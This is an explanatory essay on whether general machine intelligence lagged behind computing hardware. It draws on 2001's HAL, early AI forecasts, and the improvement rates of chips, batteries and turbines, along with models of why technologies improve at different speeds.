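# Why machine intelligence lagged behind computing hardware, and whether the gap is a real pattern

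## The comparison between electronic devices and thinking machines

In the second half of the twentieth century, computers became millions of times faster and shrank from the size of a room to the size of a hand. During the same period, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, hoped to build a machine that could think about anything a person can, but they did not succeed. Some people take this contrast as evidence that general machine intelligence is a different kind of problem from making faster chips, and probably a distant prospect. Others think the contrast depends on which years and measures one picks, or that it was real but has since ended.

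### HAL's birthday

*2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film that Stanley Kubrick made with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, gives the comparison a fixed date. It features HAL 9000, a computer that talks, sees, reads lips, plays chess, makes plans and runs a spaceship. HAL starts work on 12 January 1997 in Clarke's novel, and in 1992 in the film. David Stork, who headed a machine-learning group at the electronics company Ricoh and taught at Stanford, took the novel's date as an occasion to compare the film with real computers. In *HAL's Legacy*, the announcement of a Stanford talk about his book of the same name, Stork (1997) asked where the film-makers had been too optimistic, where they had been too pessimistic, and whether anyone could build a HAL.

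Stork thought the hardware was adequate for HAL. He estimated that a few hundred networked supercomputers could carry its computing load, as Garfinkel (1997) reported in *2001 Double Take*, an article for the magazine *Wired*. But he said researchers did not have the "organization, software, structure, programming, and learning" right. The estimate deserves some caution because nobody knew what program HAL would run, and so nobody could know how much computing it would need.

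*The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001* (2001), the Computer History Museum's unsigned abstract for a public talk, briefly compared the film with reality in February 2001. Its wording follows Stork's 1997 announcement so closely that he almost certainly wrote it. According to the abstract, reality had passed the film in chess, hardware and graphics but had fallen far short in speech, language, vision, lip-reading, planning and common sense. The film-makers had also missed some things altogether. Their astronauts have no laptops or pocket organisers, and HAL is as large as a school bus.

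Garfinkel's tour of the laboratories illustrates what "far short" meant. Commercial dictation programs could recognise more than 60,000 words, but only if the speaker paused after each one. After more than forty years of research, AT&T had put into service a telephone system that recognised six words, including "collect", "operator" and "yes". In vision, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University said that he could probably write a program to notice that an astronaut had left his helmet behind, if he was told in advance the helmet's appearance and colour. He could not write one that recognised helmets in general. Doug Lenat's company had spent thirteen years entering some two million common-sense assertions by hand into a database called Cyc, such as that dead people stay dead, but Cyc could not yet learn by itself.

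Wurth reported in *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality* that Stork concluded either the film-makers had been optimistic or the field was much harder than expected. The rest of the film offers some support for the first explanation. Kubrick and Clarke also showed a huge space station, routine commercial spaceflight and two colonies on the Moon, none of which existed by 2001. Machine intelligence was therefore one of several technologies that arrived later than in the film, and small, cheap electronics look like the exception.

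The verdict also reflects when it was made. Machines now routinely transcribe continuous speech and describe the contents of photographs, so several entries in the "far short" column would need rewriting today.

### What the early researchers had promised

Some leading researchers seriously predicted a timetable close to the film's. Accounts of the field's failures often cite three of their statements, all of which need careful interpretation.

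Herbert Simon, the economist who co-wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the prediction to 1965, the year of Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management*. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many such predictions to their originals and dates this one to 1960. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), gives the same date, which puts Simon's deadline at 1980 rather than 1985.

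Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant a machine with general intelligence, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. This reading seems too generous, since people can keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even where machines are better at everything. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) describes Simon's own example of a computer that is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer at dictation. Firms would then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, although the computer is faster at both jobs. Langlois quotes other lines from Simon's 1960 essay that are hard to read as modest claims. Simon thought that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than twenty-five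 years, and that it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving within ten. He did expect machines to take much longer to match human eyes, hands and legs.

Marvin Minsky of MIT, who advised Kubrick on the film, made the second prediction in his 1967 textbook, *Computation*. He wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This wording is well sourced, and Muehlhauser's study gives the page number. A generation from 1967 would end sometime in the 1990s, about when HAL was due.

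The third prediction is the most extravagant and the least reliable. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, one that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot hurrying along corridors when, by another historian's account, it could barely get down a straight one. Minsky's denial alone would be weak evidence, because the quotation embarrassed him, but the article has so many other errors that the quotation should not be used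 as evidence.

The failed predictions came from a group of prominent founders, and many of their colleagues had never shared their optimism. The best evidence is a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is harder to place. Mitchell quotes him from 1961 as confidently expecting something close to a science-fiction robot in ten or fifteen years, but Muehlhauser considers him a sceptic, based on other remarks from 1961 and 1963.

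A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of artificial intelligence in 1956, and hopes stayed high through the 1960s. In the early 1970s official reviews in Britain and the United States were very negative, and both governments cut their funding. Funding recovered in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists, but fell again at the end of the decade because the programs kept failing in situations the rules did not cover. Researchers in the 1990s and 2000s turned to machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from data, and often avoided the name "artificial intelligence"; Mitchell recalls being advised to leave it off her job applications in 1990. Around 2010 deep learning, which trains many-layered networks loosely modelled on the brain, began to succeed at speech, images and translation, thanks to faster chips,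 data from the web and better training methods. By 2026 systems descended from this work can hold open-ended conversations and write working software, and people disagree about whether to call them general, partly because they define the word differently.

### Three claims in one

When someone complains that computers raced ahead while AI stood still, they are usually making three claims at once:

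1. **Hardware:** electronic hardware improved exponentially.
2. **Stagnation:** general machine intelligence barely improved.
3. **Forecast:** therefore general machine intelligence is far off.

Any of these can be true or false without the others, and they call for quite different evidence.

The hardware claim is the easiest to check because hardware performance can be measured in units. An older unit is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is an elementary step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. MIPS is a rough measure because one machine's instruction may do more work than another's. The usual unit in AI today is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, while a count of FLOP measures the total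 arithmetic in a job, such as training an AI system.

"Exponentially" means that a quantity grows by the same percentage each year, however fast or slow. The most readable way to state such a rate is the doubling time. If a quantity grows at an annual rate *r*, then after *T* years it has multiplied by (1 + *r*)^*T*. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*)

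where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. A doubling every 18 months, which is a popular version of Moore's law (the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals), corresponds to growth of 59% a year: ln 1.59 is about 0.46, and 0.693 / 0.46 is 1.5 years. For growth of 1.5% a year, ln 1.015 is about 0.0149, and the doubling time comes to about 47 years. Both quantities grow exponentially. But in the 47 years that the slow one needs to double, the fast one doubles about 31 times and ends up some two billion times larger.

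Small differences in doubling time greatly change the total growth. In the 33 years between the film's release in 1968 and 2001, the year in its title, a quantity that doubles every 18 months doubles 22 times and grows by a factor of about four million. If it doubles every two years, it doubles 16.5 times and grows by a factor of roughly 93,000. A quantity that grows 1.5% a year increases by 63% over the same period.

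The formula can also be used to calculate the rate of progress between two machines. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone from 2015, does arithmetic 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704, a mainframe from 1954. That is about 21.5 doublings in 61 years, or one every 2.8 years. This rate understates the progress because it ignores price and compares a pocket-sized phone with a machine that filled a room. In 1961, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with a larger memory might possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it.

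There is no such arithmetic for the stagnation claim, because general intelligence has no agreed unit. The claim depends instead on the distinction between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and general machine intelligence, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), which means roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual tasks that people can, including ones that nobody prepared it for. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue was narrow AI. It could already beat all but a dozen people when Garfinkel wrote, and it beat the world champion a few months later, but it could do nothing except play chess. Kanade's two helmet programs, the one he could write and the one he could not, illustrate the same distinction on a small scale.

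Whether AI "barely improved" by 2001 then depends on whether narrow successes count as steps towards general intelligence. If they do, AI did not stagnate, since chess programs went from weak play to beating the world champion. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought they do not. Mitchell, who agrees with him, cites his name for the mistake, the "first-step fallacy", and his brother's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and reports progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison assumes that a series of narrow successes cannot lead to general intelligence, which is what it needs to show. But those who think it can also have a burden of proof, and nobody in 1997 could point to a measured path from chess to common sense.

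The forecast does not follow from the other two claims without a further premise about what was holding machines back. Suppose it was computing power. If a general machine needs a fixed amount, and researchers start with a millionth of that and double it every 18 months, they will have enough in 30 years. After 20 years they will have 1% of what they need and perhaps no results, and an observer who extrapolates from that record will be badly wrong about the remaining ten. If the machines instead lacked an idea, the doublings may not help, and we cannot infer from the lack of results when somebody will have it.

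Someone can also reject the stagnation claim and still expect a long wait, if progress is real but there is far to go. Garfinkel held roughly this view in 1997. He still expected some breakthroughs in the next five to ten years, but doubted that they would lead to a sentient machine for another thirty years.

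## How fast chips, batteries and power generation improved, and why the rates differ

Many things besides computer hardware have improved exponentially. Steam turbines, maize yields and electric lamps all got better by a fairly steady percentage each year for much of the twentieth century. Chips improved by a larger percentage each year.

The energy historian Vaclav Smil argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* that electronics had raised false hopes for other technologies. He put the improvement in chips at 46% a year, but concluded that most of the technologies that supply food, energy, materials and transport improve by 1.5 to 3% a year. He calculated that steam turbogenerators became about 1.5% a year more efficient at turning heat into electricity during the twentieth century, or 1.8% if the comparison ends with the combined-cycle plants of 2000, which pair a gas turbine with a steam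 turbine that runs on its waste heat. American maize yields rose by 2% a year after 1950. Indoor lamps gave 2.6% more light per watt each year between 1881 and 2014, and new American cars went 2.5% further on a gallon each year between 1973 and 2014. A few technologies have stalled, as airliner speeds did after 1958.

That 46% is misleading because it is a continuous rate, the *r* in the formula e^(*rt*). Smil was describing a doubling every 18 months, which compounds to the 59% a year worked out earlier. The difference is negligible for slow technologies, because a continuous 1.5% compounds to 1.51%, but for chips it is large enough to make the contrast Smil wanted to draw a little stronger than he made it.

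His comparison also has a weakness that works in the other direction. Comparing a bounded quantity like efficiency with an unbounded one like the number of transistors on a chip almost guarantees that energy technology will look slow. No turbine can turn more than 100% of its heat into electricity. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, put the efficiency of steam turbines at about 40% in 2000. If it kept growing by 1.5% a year, it would pass 100% in about 2062, which is impossible. It also couldn't have doubled every 18 months, because there was room for only one more doubling.

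### The measured rates

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT avoided this problem by choosing measures that aren't capped at 100%. Each one divides something useful by something scarce, such as watt-hours of storage per kilogram, engine power per dollar, or calculations per second per dollar. They collected records going back more than a century in most cases, and took the best value at each time, whatever device achieved it. The information technologies improved by 19 to 37% a year and the energy technologies by 3 to 13%. Information technology improved six to seven times as fast as energy technology in both storage and transformation, their term for calculation in information technology and for engines and motors in energy technology.

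So energy technology still looks slow when measured fairly. Koh and Magee found the same difference in speed throughout the period, including the decades before anyone had made a transistor. This counts against the common explanation that energy technology is slow because it is old and has used up its easy gains. Koh and Magee found clear signs of levelling off in only one of their measures, engine power per dollar, which had barely improved in sixty years. They suggested that engine makers may have had to use their gains for fuel economy, quietness and cleaner exhaust instead.

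The energy needed for a computation fell about as fast as its price. Koomey (2010) reported in *Why we can expect ever more amazing mobile computing devices* that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend now called Koomey's law. Jonathan Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD wrote in *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (Electronic Design, 2016) that the total gain by 2000 was more than ten billion-fold. When Koomey later examined the years after 2000 separately, he found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years (*Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*).

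Supercomputers followed a similar pattern. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, by Prieto Espinosa, Prieto Campos and colleagues, found that their energy efficiency doubled every 2.29 years, while their performance doubled every 1.85. The data covered 9,682 machines that appeared in the lists of the world's 500 fastest computers between 2008 and 2023, according to AlphaGalileo's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. Because performance grew faster than efficiency, part of the gain in speed must have come from using more power.

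Batteries are harder to place because their rate of improvement depends heavily on the type. Koh and Magee found that storage per dollar grew by only 3.1% a year between 1950 and 2005, but most of their data came from the lead-acid batteries used in cars. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, studied the lithium-ion cells that power phones, laptops and electric cars. They gathered 25 price series, which implied annual price falls of between 4.8% and 23%. After sorting the series by type of cell and adjusting for inflation, they estimated that prices fell by 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. A 13% fall in price means 15% more storage per dollar, so lithium-ion cells improved about five times as fast as the batteries in Koh and Magee's data. Their price also fell faster than the average of 4.8% a year that earlier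 research had found for energy technologies.

Ziegler and Trancik argued that even this understates the progress, because cells have also become smaller and lighter. Between 1991 and 2018, the best cells went from about 200 to over 700 watt-hours per litre, and from about 80 to over 250 watt-hours per kilogram. When they measured a cell's service as its capacity multiplied by its energy density, the price of that service fell by 17% a year instead of 13%. The adjustment is reasonable for phones, where space is limited, though Ziegler and Trancik admit that weighting capacity and energy density equally is arbitrary. It also does little to narrow the gap with chips, because a similar adjustment for speed or energy efficiency would raise the rate for chips too.

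Recent estimates of how fast chips are improving disagree. Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that computing used to become ten times cheaper about every four years, but that on her measures this had come to take about twelve, so annual growth in computing per dollar had fallen from 78% to 21%. She warned that the price data were messy and called the conclusion tentative. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that performance per dollar has grown much faster for chips designed for AI work, by about 49% a year, with a likely range of 36 to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful.

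Some of the disagreement probably comes from specialisation. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* credits the gains in AI chips to rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs that suit AI calculations. A chip that does one kind of arithmetic very well helps greatly with training a neural network but little with running a spreadsheet. The total supply of AI computing grows faster still, because customers also buy more chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in computing power sold each quarter at a factor of 2.5 per year.

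The table below converts all these figures to compound growth in what the user gets, so a falling price appears as more storage or computing per dollar. Ziegler and Trancik describe Koh and Magee's percentages as exponential coefficients, so the percentages seem to be continuous rates like Smil's, and the table converts them on that basis.

| What improved | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
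|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, at an 18-month doubling | after 1975 | 59% | 1.5 years | IEEE Spectrum |
| Computing speed per dollar | 1890–2004 | 36% | 2.2 years | Koh and Magee |
| Computing speed per dollar | years before 2017 | 21% | 3.6 years | Grace |
| AI chip performance per dollar | from 2016 | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour | 1940s–2000 | 54% | 1.6 years | Koomey |
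| Computations per kilowatt-hour | 2000–2016 | 31% | 2.6 years | Koomey |
| Supercomputer operations per unit of energy | 2008–2023 | 35% | 2.3 years | Prieto Espinosa and colleagues |
| Lithium-ion storage per dollar | 1992–2016 | 15% | 4.9 years | Ziegler and Trancik |
| Lithium-ion storage per litre | 1991–2018 | 4.7% | 15 years | Ziegler and Trancik |
| Battery storage per kilogram, all types | 1884–2005 | 2.8% | 25 years | Koh and Magee |
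| Engine power per kilogram | 1881–2002 | 5.4% | 13 years | Koh and Magee |
| Combined-cycle plant against 1900 steam turbine, efficiency | 1900–2000 | 1.8% | 39 years | IEEE Spectrum |
| Steam turbine efficiency | 1900–2000 | 1.5% | 47 years | IEEE Spectrum |

Solar cells belong partly to both groups. They generate power, but they are made of semiconductors, like chips, and Smil lists them among the technologies that the electronics revolution made better and cheaper. Power generation is therefore not inherently slow to improve. The slow rates Smil gives are for machines that burn fuel to turn a shaft.

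### Why smaller transistors were better in every way

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a computer does arithmetic by turning huge numbers of them on and off. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by the same factor *k*. Engineers call the result Dennard scaling.

Each flip of the switch uses energy in proportion to *CV*², where *V* is the voltage and *C* is the capacitance, the charge the switch must take on per volt. Shrinking the switch divides *C* by *k* and *V*² by *k*², so the energy per flip falls by a factor of *k*³. The smaller switch can also flip *k* times as often, so its power use, which is the energy per flip times the flips per second, falls by a factor of *k*². Its area falls by the same factor, so a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before.

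Suppose *k* is 1.41, the square root of two. Then twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Each runs 41% faster and uses about a third as much energy per flip, so the chip gets no hotter. Each transistor is also cheaper, because a factory prints all of them at once on a slice of silicon, and printing twice as many costs much less than twice as much. Engineers usually have to trade speed against cost or energy use, but for several decades chip designers got all of these improvements from the same change.

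It ended because designers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the voltage at which it switches falls. Past a certain point, leakage would have wasted much of a chip's power. With the voltage fixed, shrinking lowers the energy per flip only by a factor of *k* instead of *k*³, and if the switches still speed up, the heat from each square millimetre rises by a factor of *k*². Manufacturers therefore largely stopped raising speeds and put several processors, or cores, on each chip. According to Koomey and Naffziger in Electronic Design, this did not make efficiency improve at its old rate again.

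These formulas roughly predict the slowdown that Koomey measured. If transistor density doubles every two years, the energy per flip halves about every 1.3 years under full Dennard scaling, but only every four years if the voltage stays fixed. Koomey's doubling times, 1.6 years before 2000 and 2.6 years afterwards, both lie between those values. He puts the end of Dennard scaling at about 2000 and thinks it explains the slowdown, although *Sustainable Computing* (2022) treats it as only part of the cause.

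Chips have a physical limit too, but it was much further away. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for any operation that erases information. On Koomey's original trend, computers would reach that minimum by about 2050, according to *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022). On that estimate, the energy efficiency of computers in 2000 could still double about 31 times, a factor of some two billion, while that of steam turbines could double barely once. At the slower pace since 2000, the date moves to about 2080. Koomey does not accept this limit and thinks that only human cleverness restricts the trend. He has a point, because the principle applies only to operations that erase information. In theory a computer could avoid those, but nobody has built a practical machine that does.

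### Why batteries and turbines could not follow

Shrinking helps a chip because a chip handles information, and a smaller electric charge can represent a 1 or a 0 just as well as a larger one. A battery has to hold the energy itself. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar quotes the physicist Fred Schlachter, who pointed out that a big D-cell stores more energy than a small AA-cell. The ions that carry charge in a battery take up space, as do the electrodes and the liquid between them. The chemical reactions in the cell determine its voltage. Schlachter concluded that large improvements require a different chemistry, and finding one is much harder than printing the same pattern at a smaller size.

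A battery's materials limit how much energy it can store, and a rough calculation shows that the limit is low. The energy in a cell is the charge that moves between the electrodes multiplied by the voltage. In one classic lithium-ion design, each lithium ion carries one unit of charge and needs six carbon atoms in one electrode and one unit of cobalt oxide in the other. At about 3.7 volts, these materials can store at most roughly 580 watt-hours per kilogram, even if the casing, electrolyte and wiring weighed nothing. The best cells of 2018 stored over 250. Other combinations of materials have different limits, but within any one of them engineers are looking for a two- or threefold improvement, while chip designers had room to improve by a factor of billions.

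Turbines face a similar limit. A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature and gives some of it off at a low one, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the fraction it can turn into work is at most

1 − *T*cold / *T*hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 600 °C and surroundings at 25 °C, this comes to 1 − 298/873, or 66%. Combined-cycle plants do better mainly because burning gas is much hotter than steam: at 1,500 °C the limit is 83%. Any further gain requires metals and coatings that survive more heat, and those improve slowly. Making the turbine smaller does not help at all.

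Physical limits are probably not the only thing that held most energy technologies back. Koh and Magee concluded that the laws of thermodynamics do not directly account for the difference in speed. The ceiling on a turbine's efficiency does not apply to its power per kilogram, which also grew by only about 5% a year. They also found that some energy technologies improved quickly. The energy that capacitors store per kilogram grew by 14.8% a year, although they still held about a hundred times less than the best batteries.

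### Where a laptop's battery life came from

Portable electronics combine a fast technology with a slow one, and it is possible to work out roughly how much each contributed. The running time of a computer on one charge is

hours = battery energy / (energy per computation × computations per hour)

so it improves if the battery holds more or if each computation needs less.

Scientific American's *Looking forward energy efficiency from the computer to the cloud* repeats a thought experiment by the journalist Alexis Madrigal from 2011, when Koomey's law became widely known. If a MacBook Air had the energy efficiency of a computer from twenty years earlier but was otherwise unchanged, its 50-watt-hour battery would last 2.5 seconds instead of seven hours.

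This ratio of about 10,000 evidently assumes that efficiency doubled every 18 months for the whole twenty years. In Koomey's later figures, it doubled every 1.6 years up to 2000 and every 2.6 years after that. At those rates, efficiency improved about 930-fold between 1991 and 2011, and the imaginary laptop would last 27 seconds.

Ziegler and Trancik's figures imply that the energy cells store per litre grew by 4.7% a year, or about 2.5-fold over those twenty years. If the laptop kept its efficient chips but had a battery of the same size with 1991 cells, the battery would hold 20 watt-hours and run the laptop for about 2 hours and 45 minutes. Together, the improvements in chips and cells multiply running time by about 2,300, or 11.2 doublings. Better cells account for 1.3 of these doublings (12%) and lower energy per computation for the other 9.9 (88%).

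The same reasoning applies to a phone, but the split is only approximate for either device. Screens and radios also drain the battery and did not improve at the rate of Koomey's law, so the calculation understates the contribution of better cells. However, Koomey points out that computers are idle most of the time, and that from 2008 to 2016 their efficiency in ordinary use, including standby, improved faster than their efficiency at full load.

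Real laptops did not come to last 2,300 times as long. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) explains that a device doing a fixed amount of computing needs less and less battery as its chips improve. But people used most of the gain to run far more demanding software for a few hours at a time. When people say that electronic devices became smaller, faster and cheaper, they are mostly describing progress in one component, the chip, which improved enough to hide the slow progress of batteries.

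### How connections between parts slow a technology down

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) propose that a technology improves slowly if changing one part of it forces changes in many others. This explanation, which they put into a simple mathematical model, does not depend on physical ceilings.

A technology in the model consists of a number of components, each with a cost. Changing one component affects *d* components in all, counting itself. Innovation proceeds by trial and error:

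1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than the old total, and otherwise go back to the old design.

Suppose a redesigned component is equally likely to have any cost between 0 and 1, and engineers have already reduced every component's cost to 0.1. If a component can be changed on its own, a random redesign has a one in ten chance of lowering its cost. If changing it means changing two others as well, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, and the chance of that is 0.3³/6, or about one in 220. Successful changes become rarer as more components have to change together, and this effect grows as the design improves.

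After many attempts *t*, the cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ *t*^(−1/(γ*d*))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and equals 1 in the example above. With γ = 1 and *d* = 1, each doubling of the number of attempts halves the cost. With *d* = 3, a doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, which McNerney and colleagues note is a common figure for real technologies. Cutting the cost to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts if *d* is 1, a thousand times as many if *d* is 3, and ten billion times as many if *d* is 10. The total number of components does not affect the exponent, so a technology can have a great many components and still improve quickly if they are independent.

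In real designs some parts have more connections than others, so the model replaces *d* with *d*\*, which measures the worst bottleneck. A component can improve when engineers redesign it or when they redesign something else that affects it. Each component is scored by the number of parts involved in whichever of these redesigns involves the fewest, and *d*\* is the highest score. In the long run the component with that score accounts for most of the remaining cost, and the whole technology can improve only as fast as it does. If there is a single bottleneck, costs barely move for long periods and then drop suddenly when engineers improve that component, while a design with several equally bad bottlenecks improves more smoothly.

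The formula accurately predicted the long-run rates in McNerney and colleagues' computer simulations of their model. Applying it to a real turbine or chip is harder because, as they acknowledge, the value of *d*\* depends on how finely one divides the machine into parts. The model also assumes that changes are tried at random, which is not how engineers work. It is best understood as showing that interdependence alone could produce large differences in speed, even if every part were equally easy to improve.

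Koh and Magee reached a similar view by looking at history. They suggest that information technology progresses faster because it is more modular, so engineers can improve one part without redesigning the rest. They rely on the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument that the signals inside a computer carry so little power that a designer can connect parts and ignore the energy lost at the connection. In a power station or a car engine, the same losses would waste fuel or melt components, so engineers have to match the parts to each other, and improving one may mean redesigning those around it. This would also explain why the transmission of electric power improved by 13.2% a year, while the transmission of mechanical power by belts and shafts improved by only 0.7%.

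Koh and Magee call this a possible explanation and say they have not ruled out others, such as differences in demand. Demand is a serious alternative because a better chip makes new products possible, and people will pay for those, while a new power station supplies customers with the same electricity as an old one. The old station may also run for decades before anybody wants to replace it.

### The growing effort behind Moore's law

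In the model of McNerney and colleagues, cost falls with the number of attempts to improve a technology. If the number of attempts per year grows exponentially at a continuous rate *g*, the cost falls at a rate of *g*/(γ*d*\*) a year. A technology can therefore improve quickly either because its parts are independent or because the number of attempts per year grows quickly.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that sustaining the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper treats a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. If 18 times as many researchers produce the same percentage growth, the productivity of each has fallen by a factor of 18, or by 6 to 7% a year.

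Moore's law seems to have depended heavily on growing research effort. If density doubles every two years, its continuous growth rate is about 35% a year. By Bloom and colleagues' accounting, a chip industry with the research staff of the early 1970s would today achieve an eighteenth of that, or about 2% a year, the rate at which American maize yields have been growing. This calculation assumes that the growth rate is strictly proportional to research effort. It also ignores the fact that a smaller industry would have made less progress and so would still have easier problems left to solve. But it suggests that a good part of the difference between chips and other technologies reflects how fast research effort grew.

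A reply in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would take it from roughly 32 million times the original level to 64 million. According to the reply, there is no reason to expect this to take as few people as going from one to two, and Bloom and colleagues find a decline only because they assume constant effort should produce steady exponential growth. This is a fair criticism of how they describe the result, but it does not change the result, which is that the industry needed far more researchers to keep the percentage growth rate constant. The industry could pay for them because each generation of chips sold so well.

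Comparing annual rates of improvement across technologies, including artificial intelligence, therefore mixes up how hard each technology was to improve with how much people spent on it.

### Hardware as the exception

In *No Silver Bullet*, an essay first presented in 1986, the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that software was progressing at a normal speed and hardware was the anomaly (Brooks, 1987). He was answering managers who wanted to know why the cost of software did not fall like the cost of computers. He estimated that hardware's performance for its price had risen a millionfold in 30 years, which is a doubling every 18 months, and said that no other technology in the history of civilisation had improved so much so quickly. He credited a change in manufacturing, from assembling computers out of separate parts to producing them by a continuous industrial process.

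Brooks also thought that software could never improve in the same way. He divided its difficulties into accidents, which come from the tools programmers use, and the essence, which is working out precisely what the program should do and how its pieces fit together. Better tools had removed many of the accidents. He credited high-level programming languages, which are closer to ordinary mathematics than to machine instructions, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. But such a gain can happen only once, and it leaves the essential difficulties in place. He predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times more productive within a decade, although steady work on many separate improvements might.

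His reason resembles the model of McNerney and colleagues. A chip repeats the same few elements, and a bigger chip has more of them. In a program no two parts are alike, because a programmer who notices two similar parts merges them. A bigger program therefore has more distinct parts, and the number of ways they can affect each other grows faster than the number of parts.

Brooks was right that computer hardware improved unusually fast, but other information technologies did too. In Koh and Magee's data, the storage and transmission of information had improved by around 20% a year since the nineteenth century, and computing improved faster still. Almost all other technologies improved by a few per cent a year, and lithium-ion cells, at 15%, were among the fastest of them.

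This considerably weakens the original complaint about AI. If hardware is the exception, then AI fell behind it just as batteries, turbines, cars, maize and ordinary software did, and the lag is no evidence that machine intelligence is unusually difficult. To show that it is, someone would have to find that AI had progressed slowly even compared with ordinary technologies, which improve much more slowly than chips. That comparison is hard to make without a unit of general intelligence.

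The comparison with turbines and maize is incomplete because AI programs run on computers. Turbine designers gained only indirectly from cheaper computing, while the main machine AI researchers used came to deliver a million times more computing per dollar over thirty years. The doubling of transistor counts every 18 months is no reason to expect intelligence to double as fast, but it is reasonable to ask why such a large increase in one of its inputs did not produce a machine with general intelligence.

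## Why exponential growth in computing power can yield only linear gains in ability

A machine's ability may grow with the number of times its computing power has doubled, rather than in proportion to the computing power itself. A millionfold increase is only about twenty doublings, so if each doubling brings a small improvement, thirty years of exponential growth can look like slow progress.

### Searching through every possibility

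The simplest example is a search without any clues. Imagine a lock with *n* switches, each either on or off, that opens at only one setting. There are 2^*n* settings to try. A computer that tries a million settings a second gets through about 86 billion in a day, which is enough for a lock with 36 switches. A computer twice as fast can manage 37 switches in a day, and one a thousand times as fast can manage 46. In general, a computer that tries *s* settings a second for *t* seconds can open a lock with

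*n* = log₂(*s* × *t*)

switches, where log₂ counts the doublings needed to get from 1 to a given number.

If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would double 22 times between 1968 and 2001, and the largest lock a computer could open in a day would grow from 36 switches to 58. That 61% gain is about the same as a steam turbine makes in that time.

Many problems that seem to require thought involve a series of choices. A planner chooses one action after another, and a mathematician chooses the steps of a proof. With ten options at each step, there are 10,000 possible plans of four steps and a million plans of six, so a computer needs to be a hundred times faster to look two steps further ahead.

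### Search speed and chess ratings

Chess is the best test of this idea because people have measured the strength of chess programs for decades. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Programmers call one move by one player a ply. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined all of them would need about 35 times as much computing to look one ply further ahead.

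Good programs avoid much of this work by using alpha-beta search. Once the program has found one reply that ruins a move, it can reject the move without examining the other replies. At best, each extra ply then multiplies the work by the square root of 35, or about six, instead of by 35. In *Deep Blue System Overview* (1995), Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, the engineers who were building IBM's chess machine, gave six as the average in practice.

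Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The expected score depends only on the difference between ratings, so a rating of zero has no special meaning.

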